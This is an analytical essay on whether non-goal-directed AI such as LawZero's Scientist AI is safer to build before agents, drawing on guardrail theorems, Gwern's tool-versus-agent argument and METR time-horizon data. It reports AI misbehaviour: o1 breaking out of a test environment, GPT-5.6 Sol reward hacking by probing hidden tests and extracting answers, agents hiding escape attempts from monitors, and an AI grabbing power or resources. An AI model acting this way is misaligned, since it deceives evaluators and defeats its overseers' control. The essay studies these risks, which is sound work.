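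Ordinary code around the predictor decides which answers to release. It includes a guardrail that uses the predictor to estimate the probability *p* of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), by a set amount. For example, an answer that raises the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 raises the log-odds by about 1.1, so a guardrail with a limit of 1 would withhold it.

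The main theorem puts an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would add too much risk even behind the guardrail:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If untrained predictors with random settings are grouped by how well they score on the training objective, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the most that training can multiply this share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines, but it is hard to show that *R* and *C* are small. Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

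They expect *C* to be small because nothing in training favours dangerous predictors. They expect *R* to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 crucial messages for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

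Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the example may make the danger look more remote than it is. A predictor that had never learned to recognise one form of manipulation could misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason, and such predictors might be fairly common. Bengio and colleagues recognise that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous. They argue that these cases should be rare but have not established this for any specific scenario.

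LawZero has proved a theorem that depends on unproven assumptions. It has specified what the data-sorting software must do but has not provided a finished algorithm, and it leaves empirical validation to future work. The paper proposes a test in which researchers train many predictors and look for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not prove it.

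LawZero has also published an experiment in which existing language models could often detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. This may help show whether a model could tell that it was in training, but it does not test Scientist AI. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale.

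### Whether a predictor would resist correction

Supporters of building non-goal-directed systems first hope that these systems will have no motive to resist correction, will give people more time to prepare for agents, and will provide tools that make those agents safer. The first hope is the most plausible. A system that does not choose its answers for their effects has no reason to stop people from retraining it or switching it off, even if it can predict how an agent would try to stop them.

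Some earlier proposals for oracles relied on isolating a finished superintelligence. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites a 2012 argument by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom that isolation offers little guarantee if the oracle is misaligned. LawZero is trying to stop its system from developing preferences at all, which would be much better if it works.

Something goal-directed could still form inside the network by accident. Bengio and colleagues hope the Explainer would reveal this by stating the reasons for a prediction in words, but admit that the network could contain beliefs the Explainer never states. An online commenter raised another problem with training methods that produce less agency. If they also produce less ability for the same computing power, developers may use more computing power to reach the ability they need, which could bring back some of the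 agency.

Even a perfectly disinterested predictor can become part of an agent if someone puts it in a scaffold with a goal. LawZero wants any such goals to be in code that people can read, which should make them easier to check than goals hidden in a network. But its safety case does not cover agents built on the predictor, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as a current research direction.

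### Whether building predictors first buys time

If predictors could do most of the valuable work, companies would have less to gain from agents and might develop them more slowly. There is little sign of this so far. In early 2026, Infobae's *Uno de los 'padrinos de la IA' afirma haber hallado una solución* reported Bengio's view that most leading laboratories were still betting on autonomous agents, under pressure to make immediate profits and cut costs. He has also urged companies to stop developing ever more capable systems, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, so presumably he doesn't expect an alternative alone to slow them down enough.

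LawZero also started small, with $30 million in initial funding and just over a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method and then convince donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading systems. Agents already exist, so Scientist AI can come first only in the sense of becoming powerful and trustworthy before agents become catastrophically dangerous. If the large version takes too long to build, little time may be left for it to help before agents reach that point.

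### Whether predictors would make later agents safer

A guardrail is useful even if companies go ahead with agents. But according to TRT World, Bengio says it must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. Otherwise, the agent might find a harmful plan that the guardrail does not recognise.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues from its theorems that a Scientist AI filtering the requests sent to a more powerful agent could not reliably block all the harmful ones. If the two systems were equally capable, the Scientist AI would probably cost about as much to run as the agent, so there would be little reason to use the untrusted agent.

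One answer is that Bengio and his co-authors intend the guardrail for agents that other people build despite the risks. Those people would have to be willing to pay for a second system roughly as large as the agent itself. The guardrail would also have more information than a filter that sees only requests, because LawZero wants it to analyse an agent's actions, responses and history. It should therefore catch more harmful plans, but it isn't guaranteed to catch them all.

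An imperfect guardrail could still be well worth having. If an agent proposed 1,000 harmful actions and the guardrail blocked 99% of them, 10 would get through. That might be acceptable if people could reverse the damage, but not if a single action could cause an existential catastrophe.

The benefits for safety research are harder to assess because nobody has yet shown that a trained Scientist AI can do this research. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that probabilistic predictions are enough to design experiments without a reinforcement-learning agent, and that a system can model agents without being one. Both claims seem reasonable. In principle, researchers could use a predictor to forecast how a proposed agent would behave before they built it. But in the worked example, building non-goal-directed systems first was safer only if it brought the later risk below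 about 15%, and LawZero's theorem doesn't estimate that risk.

### An honest oracle with a dangerous user

The safety case for non-goal-directed AI does not cover deliberate misuse. A perfectly honest oracle would answer a poisoner's questions as accurately as a doctor's. According to Infobae, Bengio accepts that even a safe method could do harm in the wrong hands and says it needs strong governance alongside it.

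The guardrail might help somewhat, since it could withhold an answer if the predictor forecast that someone would use the answer for the specified harm. But a user could ask for a dangerous plan in small, innocent-looking pieces. Bengio and colleagues recognise that many individually acceptable releases might add up to a larger effect, and leave this to be checked for each deployment. Whoever controls the code could also switch the guardrail off.

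*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* points out that an oracle is a potentially powerful resource with limited computing power, so somebody has to decide whom it serves. A government or company that kept a strong oracle to itself could gain a large advantage over everyone else. The advantage might not last, because building an oracle would suggest to others that they could do the same.

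People could misuse an oracle to do visible harm well before it was able to cause a catastrophe, which also complicates the objection that an oracle's harm may first appear when it is already very powerful. This would warn people about users, but might teach them little about machines that pursue goals. If LawZero is right that a predictor becomes more honest with more computing power, stronger oracles should also be less likely to deceive people. But they would make misuse more dangerous, because they would give malicious users better answers.

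### Prohibiting agents and keeping the planners

The planning-overhang post warned that later agents could use any skill that developers build into non-goal-directed systems. A commenter replied that the solution was obviously to prohibit the creation of goal-maximising agents and use scaffolded language models instead, which could meet much of the demand for agents without maximising anything. The commenter thought the world was extremely lucky to have powerful models that posed no existential threat because they were not agentic, and that speeding up agents would waste this advantage. The commenter also doubted that researchers' love of making things made agents inevitable, since geneticists would probably love to experiment with cloning too, yet clones are noticeably scarce.

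Cloning shows that societies can hold back a technology that some researchers want. But a ban on agents would have to be very effective, because a single dangerous agent could use any good planners it had access to. The ban would also have to distinguish the agents it prohibited from the scaffolded models it allowed, even though a language model in a scaffold can itself be goal-directed. The commenter probably meant to ban systems that maximise a goal regardless of the consequences, and to allow those that carry out limited tasks under human control.

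Training makes this line harder to draw. *Time* reports that developers reward models for series of actions that solve maths or coding problems. A regulator would have to decide how much such training a model could receive before it counted as a banned agent, and might not be able to tell from the scaffold whether a model had passed that limit.

Another participant in the same discussion argued that people who open up a route to dangerous AI can't expect everyone else to stop when they do. On this view, responsible researchers prioritise work that helps even if others are hasty. A guardrail meets this standard better than a prohibition because it can protect people while others are still building agents. But its developers would have to restrict access to the predictor inside it, or those agents could use the predictor to plan.

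## The argument that the order cannot be chosen or does not decide the outcome

Advocates of either order assume that people can choose which kind of system becomes dangerous first, and that the choice affects the outcome. Some critics say that competition will turn non-goal-directed systems into goal-directed ones whatever anyone prefers. Others say that both orders lead to the same catastrophe.

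### Why people let machines act

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, responds to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that advanced AI should work like Google Maps, which he called a tool. A tool and an agent both work out which action would score best, but the tool displays that action and the agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate working out an action from carrying it out in nearly all software, and so could choose to build the tool, the safer version.

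Gwern replies that the safer version is too slow. Suppose a trading program takes one second to choose a trade, and its supervisor takes another second to approve it. However fast the program becomes, the two together can never work more than twice as fast as they do now. If *M* is the machine's time and *H* is the human's, removing the human multiplies the speed by:

(*M* + *H*) / *M*

Suppose a program and its human supervisor each take one second per step. Removing the supervisor makes the work 2 times as fast. Once the program needs only a tenth of a second, removing the supervisor makes the work 11 times as fast. So the faster the program gets, the more its owner gains by removing the supervisor, even if the program is worse than the supervisor in other ways.

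The supervisor may also stop being much use, like the humans who played chess in teams with computers. Gwern writes that from about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong thing, increasingly decided these games. People who rely on a machine also lose the skill needed to check it. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) describes a company whose AI officially only gives advice but in practice runs the company, because the advice has never been wrong and nobody wants to risk their job by ignoring it.

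YouTube has already replaced a system that predicted which video a user would watch next with something closer to an agent, which used reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. According to Gwern, the lead researcher called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, and said it could lead users towards a different state instead of recommending familiar content.

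Armed forces have further reasons to remove people from decisions, which Sotala listed in a comment on one of Shah's essays, drawing on a 2016 review by the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Remotely piloted drones need a constant radio link, but an enemy can jam it, and a submarine cannot use one while hiding. Air combat already tests the limits of human reaction speed, and some missile defences give their operators only a few seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Watching a drone is monotonous, which causes accidents, and the operators are expensive.

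Large losses do not seem to remove the pressure to automate. A software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 2012, yet automated trading continued. Sotala inferred that some companies would put an AI in charge of their business if the potential profit were large enough.

Wei Dai suggested that groups that don't trust one another could build an agent together and check that its goal fairly combines their aims. If this let them cooperate more efficiently than their rivals, the rivals might have to join them or build agents of their own. He also warned that competition could push non-goal-directed designs back towards being goal-directed.

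Shah accepted that people might build dangerous agents because they underestimated the risk or were racing one another, but hoped to convince everyone involved that the risk was real. Convincing them may not be enough. Knight Capital bore most of its own loss, but a global catastrophe would harm everyone. A company that fully understands the risk may still go ahead if it thinks its rivals would build the same system anyway.

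### Whether acting also makes a system more intelligent

Gwern's less familiar claim is that agents will be better even at answering questions, because a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a system has to find a material's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within about a degree. It needs roughly 1,000 tests if the temperatures are random, but ten are enough if it can choose each one, because it can try 500 degrees, then 250 or 750, and keep halving the range. In simple problems like this one, choosing the tests reduces the number needed for an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

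A system can also choose which parts of a question to concentrate on, how long to keep computing, and how to design the next network. When the task is to control something, the system may have to choose its own actions to learn at all. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip an object, so a record of its movements contains almost no successes to learn from. An agent can repeat whatever came closest and improve on it. AlphaGo's network began by predicting the moves in human games, but it rose from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

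Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that an agent should never do worse than a tool, given enough data to learn when acting helps, because it can always answer the question without acting. The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and does not show which one people can build sooner or more cheaply. He concedes that systems with more choices are harder to build and may need much more computing power to train.

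A reader who worked in high-frequency trading objected that choosing your own training examples is very far from full autonomy. He said that trading programs were among the most autonomous AI systems in use, but could take only a narrow range of actions. His objection seems right, because a network that chooses which photograph to study next has no plan to change anything in the world, and most of Gwern's examples are like this. They are good evidence that choice helps a system learn, but much weaker evidence that the most intelligent systems must pursue goals outside their own training.

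Another critic argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a large, fixed body of data, and that agents are a specialised use of that intelligence. That would help explain why capable language predictors came before capable agents, but it would also make a predictor easy to turn into an agent. One participant in the debate recalled that within weeks of programmers getting access to OpenAI's language model in June 2020, somebody had connected it to a command line and tried to make it act by itself.

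### Goals that the developers did not intend

Developers who want a non-goal-directed system may also fail to build one. Wei Dai objected that an imitator of a goal-directed person must itself reason towards goals. He added that an imitator unable to cope with unfamiliar situations would be more like a tool than a replacement for an agent.

Shah replied that an imitator's goals could still be borrowed from the person it imitates. If he changes his mind about a goal and his assistant switches to the new one, the assistant was never really directed at the old goal, so it had no reason to protect that goal by gathering resources or resisting correction. Another participant asked what would make it switch, since a network that had learned from a person's past behaviour and then stopped learning would probably carry on with the old goal. Shah agreed, and said he had in mind a system that continued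 to learn from the person. His argument therefore doesn't cover an imitator that stops learning after training.

A goal could also arise from the system's search for an answer. Gwern quotes Nick Bostrom's warning that a tool versatile enough to replace a superintelligent agent might need very powerful internal planning. Its plan for finding a solution might begin with acquiring more computers and getting rid of anyone who could interrupt it. Bostrom thought it would then be better to build an agent openly, so that programmers could more easily see what determines its output. One counterargument is that making an accurate prediction is a short-term aim, for which taking control of the world would rarely be worthwhile. This counterargument is weaker for a system that can spend months on a question than for one that predicts the next word.

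*Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool without any goal might still recommend being used as an agent. Suppose its owner asks for the best plan that uses only the owner's resources. The AI is one of those resources, so the best plan would tend to use it as an agent. The owner could refuse, but would have to give up what looks like the best plan.

Even Google Maps may not be as passive as Karnofsky supposed. Gwern notes that Google presumably runs constant experiments on its users to increase traffic and advertising revenue, and that drivers change road conditions by following the app's directions. Although the map has no goal of its own, the map, the company and the drivers together may behave somewhat like an agent.

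Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think the problem goes beyond commercial choice. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the book's website, argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of a test environment to fix a faulty test. But OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, so its behaviour is weak evidence about a predictor trained the way LawZero proposes.

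### How long people could hold an order

These arguments make it unlikely that the world will use only non-goal-directed AI forever, but they don't show that nobody can influence which kind is built first. Gwern calls reliance on tools a highly unstable equilibrium, but accepts that regulation and fear of very bad outcomes could slow or stop the adoption of agents in some cases. An unstable equilibrium might still last ten years, and supporters of building non-goal-directed AI first need it to last only until that AI has made agents safer.

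Supporters of building agents early can also argue from the same commercial pressure. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, the 2024 post that recommended speeding up agent research, assumes that people will build agents anyway. If so, the practical choice is whether agents arrive sooner or later. But the stronger the commercial pressure, the less difference a few safety-minded researchers can make by speeding up the work.

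### Whether both orders end in the same place

Shah asked the 2019 commenter whether somebody wouldn't eventually build a goal-directed AI powerful enough to cause an existential catastrophe. If somebody did, building a weak agent first would only have postponed the disaster.

The strength of Shah's objection depends on what the first accident changes. Suppose the world survives an accident and then faces a 2% risk of existential catastrophe every year. Over 50 years, the total risk is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If the accident changes nothing, the objection succeeds. But if it leads to rules and research that cut the yearly risk to 0.2%, the total falls to about 10%. Powerful goal-directed systems may still arrive in those 50 years, but people would be better prepared for them.

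A delay by itself would do much less. If the accident stopped AI development for ten years and nobody used the time to make AI safer, the world would face the same 50 years of risk a decade later.

The accident could also leave humanity less able to deal with the next one, which is a serious problem for the early-agent argument. Sotala defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill ten million or more people, and suggests that a disaster of this size could weaken institutions and make it harder for people to plan and cooperate. A later AI project might then fail even more badly. If the yearly risk rose from 2% to 3%, the total risk over 50 years would be about 78%.

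Shah's question is equally hard for people who want non-goal-directed systems first. Somebody could eventually put a safe predictor in a loop with a dangerous goal, or build an agent without using the predictor. In the example, the world would still face a 64% risk even if the predictor were completely harmless. Scientist AI would have to be safe itself and also reduce the danger from later agents.

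### The case for a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that experience with weak systems would reduce the later danger enough. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares AI companies with NASA after a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft, and they traced the probable cause to a wire with damaged insulation near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the next seven missions sent to land on the Moon succeeded.

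Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers can't investigate a model in this way because they grow models by training instead of designing each part. When a model misbehaves, developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what caused it. Models' flattery of users was still a problem in August 2025, months after highly publicised cases in which it had contributed to psychosis and suicide.

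People might draw the wrong lesson even from an accident they understand well. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence able to kill everyone not to make a clumsy mistake that gives people a chance to shut it down. Any disaster that people survive would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system. Suppose a company stops a weak agent from copying itself by penalising every attempt its monitors catch. The method might work until an agent is capable enough to recognise when it is being monitored, and by then the company may have no failed attempts to learn from.

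They conclude that governments should halt the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, and that humanity should not build superintelligence. They don't want to wait for a clearer warning, partly because they doubt that people would respond well to one.

The comparison with NASA is stronger for failures inside a model than for failures in the systems around it. If an agent escapes through a badly configured network, engineers can find the gap and close it even if they can't explain why the agent looked for one. That lesson would partly carry over to stronger agents, but those agents might find gaps nobody knew about.

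A reader of the book also questioned whether there would be a sharp divide between systems too weak to defeat humanity and systems certain to do so. Many AIs might be competing with one another. Sotala writes that an AI that expects a rival to overtake it might try to seize power early, despite a slim chance of success. The lessons from a failed attempt should be more relevant because the system would be much closer to the dangerous level, but the attempt could also kill a great many people.

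Another reader replied that a warning gives people time, but they still have to work out how to use it. If AI improves gradually, safety methods may break one or two at a time and researchers can repair them, but if it improves suddenly, many may break at once. Slowing down for a couple of years might be enough if alignment turns out to be fairly easy. If it is very hard, people may need a much longer halt to find a different way of building AI.

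Someone who favours early agents can accept that technical lessons transfer badly and still value the political ones. Governments are unlikely to stop a profitable industry unless they believe it is dangerous, and an accident might convince them. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a minor disaster could lead to a ban if officials were already prepared to act.

Someone who favours non-goal-directed systems can argue that if trial and error with agents is unreliable, researchers need systems whose safety rests on theory. LawZero's theorem is an attempt at this. But its assumptions need testing too, and researchers would have to start with small predictors and hope that the results hold for much larger ones. This problem is less severe if a predictor has no motive to hide its faults, but the tests are partly meant to establish whether it has one.

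A halt would face the pressures that Gwern describes, since any country or company that secretly broke it could gain a large advantage. But regulators would not have to decide whether each new frontier model counted as an agent. If the halt were temporary, people would still have to decide which kind of system to develop first when it ended.

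## Do capable non-goal-directed models make the first dangerous agents stronger?

According to the planning-overhang argument, the first dangerous agent will be stronger if its builders can start from a good predictor. Something similar happens in chess, where Leela had a stronger network than AlphaZero and was still 388 Elo points ahead when both used search. Developers built strong language predictors before turning them into agents, so we can now check the argument against what happened.

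If language models had an overhang, agents should have stayed weak while predictors improved, because the agents lacked something other than knowledge, such as the persistence to finish a long task. Once somebody supplied what was missing, agents should have improved much faster than predictors. They should then slow to the predictors' pace when they have used up the accumulated ability. Without that slowdown, rapid improvement in agents could mean that AI progress in general has sped up.

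### The agent programs of 2023

AutoGPT, an open-source program from early 2023, resembled the system the 2024 post imagined, but it became popular before it worked in practice. This counts against the strongest version of the overhang argument, in which an agent can gain a language model's planning ability just by prompting it. GPT-4 could write a sensible plan for raising money, but a program that repeatedly prompted it for the next step usually couldn't carry out the plan.

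Voyager, a program that played the video game Minecraft, did better. It gave a language model a written description of the game and let the model act by writing code. Voyager played worse when its developers removed parts of this scaffold, so a scaffold could bring out some of a model's unused ability, at least when programmers designed it for one game.

Two years later, agents still had trouble with long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, reported that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. Either an overhang or simple unreliability could explain this. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. It will finish a 10-step task 82% of the time, but a 100-step task only 13%. If its reliability rises to 99.5% a step,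 it will finish the 100-step task 61% of the time. A small, steady improvement in the predictor could therefore produce a large improvement in the agent, without anyone adding a missing part.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizons are the best record of how agents have improved. METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. It then puts a model in a scaffold, runs it six times on each task, and checks for cheating.

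Finally, they fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. In simplified form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs to do the task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and *k* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *k* is 1, the agent should succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore half an hour.

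A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and an agent's chance of success varies from task to task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

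The tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained and a computer can score them. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. METR also times people who have little background on the task, so an employee who already knows the project might finish much sooner.

### From minutes to days

METR (2026) published these estimates in January, using a suite of 228 tasks:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
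|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

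METR also put Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, at about four minutes. So horizons hardly moved for a year, then grew about fifteenfold in the next eleven months. During that rise, in late 2024, OpenAI began releasing models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The timing fits an overhang quite well, although anyone can find a flat stretch followed by a jump by picking the right models.

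In METR's fitted trends, which use more of the data, horizons doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Doubling every 196 days means growing nearly fourfold in a year, while doubling every 89 days means growing about 17-fold. The choice of tasks affects these figures. METR's earlier task suite gave a doubling time of 109 days for the period since 2024.

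Measurement became harder as agents improved. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In January, the suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. METR can't distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 200-hour one if a model can do nearly every task in the suite.

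*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update for METR, used much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is a little slower than January's doubling time of 89 days, but the tasks are different, so the change doesn't show that an overhang is running out.

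The rapid growth is probably real. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

Agents did go through a weak period, contrary to what the strongest version of the overhang argument would suggest. For about two years they could do only tasks that take a skilled person minutes. But they were too weak to do much harm, and they improved quickly. By the time OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the best models could already do many software tasks that take a person hours.

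### Why a general index cannot settle it

An overhang should make agents improve faster than the predictors inside them, so it would help to compare METR's horizons with a more general measure. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) lists index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The best score has also risen faster since about April 2024.

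The two measures seem to move together. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives Epoch's estimate that the index has grown 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version rose 16.4 points a year from August 2025. By Naam's rule, these rates would mean doublings every 4.3 and 3.7 months respectively. Both doubling times are close to METR's figures.

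The index and the horizons could have risen together even if there was an overhang, because the index doesn't measure the predictor alone. Epoch scores finished models, after companies have trained them to reason and write software. If that training released unused ability, it would have raised both. Both would also have risen if companies had started building better predictors more quickly. Neither scale shows how much more dangerous a model becomes with each extra point or doubling.

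Epoch AI offers a better clue. It found acceleration on three measures that lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. It found none on a test that gave models no external tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on. We would roughly expect this pattern if reinforcement learning caused the acceleration. But Epoch had only about a year of data on that test from before the reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration there.

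Even if reinforcement learning caused the rise, the fast growth might be temporary. One forecaster argued in early 2026 that companies had been raising the share of their computing power devoted to reinforcement learning from a low level, and that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027 once that share was large. We would expect such a slowdown if there had been an overhang.

AI systems now help to build their successors, though, and this could hide it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes the main findings of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It thought that AI assistance with research probably explained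 most of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusion. Naam also notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to increased spending and other inputs. If METR is right, however, the overhang argument left out an effect of the order of building. Agents made from strong predictors can help build even stronger predictors, which shortens the time between the first dangerous agent and a much more capable one.

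### Scaffolds, training and the underlying model

An agent's ability comes from its scaffold, its training as an agent and its base model (the predictor that developers start from). The scaffold's share is the easiest to estimate. In January 2026, METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, and compared the two. On the new tasks, GPT-4o had a time horizon of 6 minutes in Vivaria and 5 in Inspect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 56 and 57, and o3 had 116 and 119.

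The differences were larger on the old tasks, where GPT-4o and o3 both scored significantly higher in Vivaria, but they were small compared with the more than twentyfold gap between GPT-4o and o3. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* adds that METR tested most of its earlier models in one standard scaffold. Better scaffolds therefore can't explain most of the growth in horizons. This doesn't show that scaffolds are unimportant, because a model still needs some kind of loop and tools to act at all, and a specialised scaffold like Voyager's may help more than a general one.

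Separating the effects of agent training from those of the base model is much harder. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced time horizons, attributes the gains mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. But the paper compares finished models, and either better agent training or a better base model could have led to all of these improvements.

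The tasks that agents still do badly provide indirect evidence about how much of their progress comes from better base models and how much from reinforcement learning. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because a computer can't easily check the result. If better base models were responsible for most of the progress, we might expect more progress on these tasks too. This suggests that reinforcement learning contributed a lot, but the judgement tasks may just be harder.

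Progress on real work has also been uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Employees may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the agents improved.

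Naam used the companies' data to estimate the length of the longest tasks that agents could complete 80% of the time. His estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for impossible or ambiguous requests, and nine minutes at Google. Projections from the capability index were 33 and 41 times as long. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index.

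Someone who believes in the overhang could say that these models still have a lot of unused ability, which a better scaffold or more training would release, while a skeptic could say that they lack abilities the benchmarks don't test. The first explanation is more worrying, because a company could then make a much more capable agent without building a new predictor.

### What Christiano and Habryka expected

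In 2023, alignment researcher Paul Christiano debated Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, about how companies would build capable agents. The method matters because the first dangerous agent would be easier to control if people could understand it, even if a strong predictor made it more capable.

Christiano expected agents to work in readable steps that people would each rate highly as a way towards the goal, so even a model of that time would avoid a plan people would find unacceptable. Better ways of combining these steps would also let companies reach a given level of ability with a weaker model, which would be less likely to deceive anyone. He thought such agents could become as useful as people before there was serious reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend.

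Habryka thought companies would instead train agents on whole tasks in complicated, game-like environments, rewarding them for the result. He pointed out that AutoGPT did not work, and said he knew of hardly any tasks where splitting up the work did better than a good prompt. He also expected models to do more of their reasoning internally, so what they wrote down would reflect it less faithfully. He considered this one of the worst ways for AI to develop if people wanted to align it.

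Christiano replied that models already did much better when they reasoned in writing, which they had learned to do by copying people. He predicted a growing gap between how well models did when answering immediately and how well they did with written reasoning and tools. He expected training on whole tasks to make at most a marginal difference, perhaps less than the training that already made chatbots helpful. Another participant, citing Voyager, thought that for many tasks someone would build a clumsy but passable scaffold before anyone trained an agent to do the task properly.

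Habryka was closer to the truth about training. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, as Newsroom America reports. METR's comparison of scaffolds suggests that clever ways of splitting up the work have mattered less. Scaffolds produced the first working agents in some areas, but not the agents with the longest horizons.

Serious reward hacking also arrived earlier than Christiano hoped. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same basic scaffold. In one task the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. In another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR said prompts can affect how often a model cheats, and that the model's measured horizon depended heavily on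 how METR treated the cheating. In November, thezvi warned users about reward hacking in the newer GPT-6.2 Astra (*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*), one of the models that failed to meet Epoch's standard for an employee.

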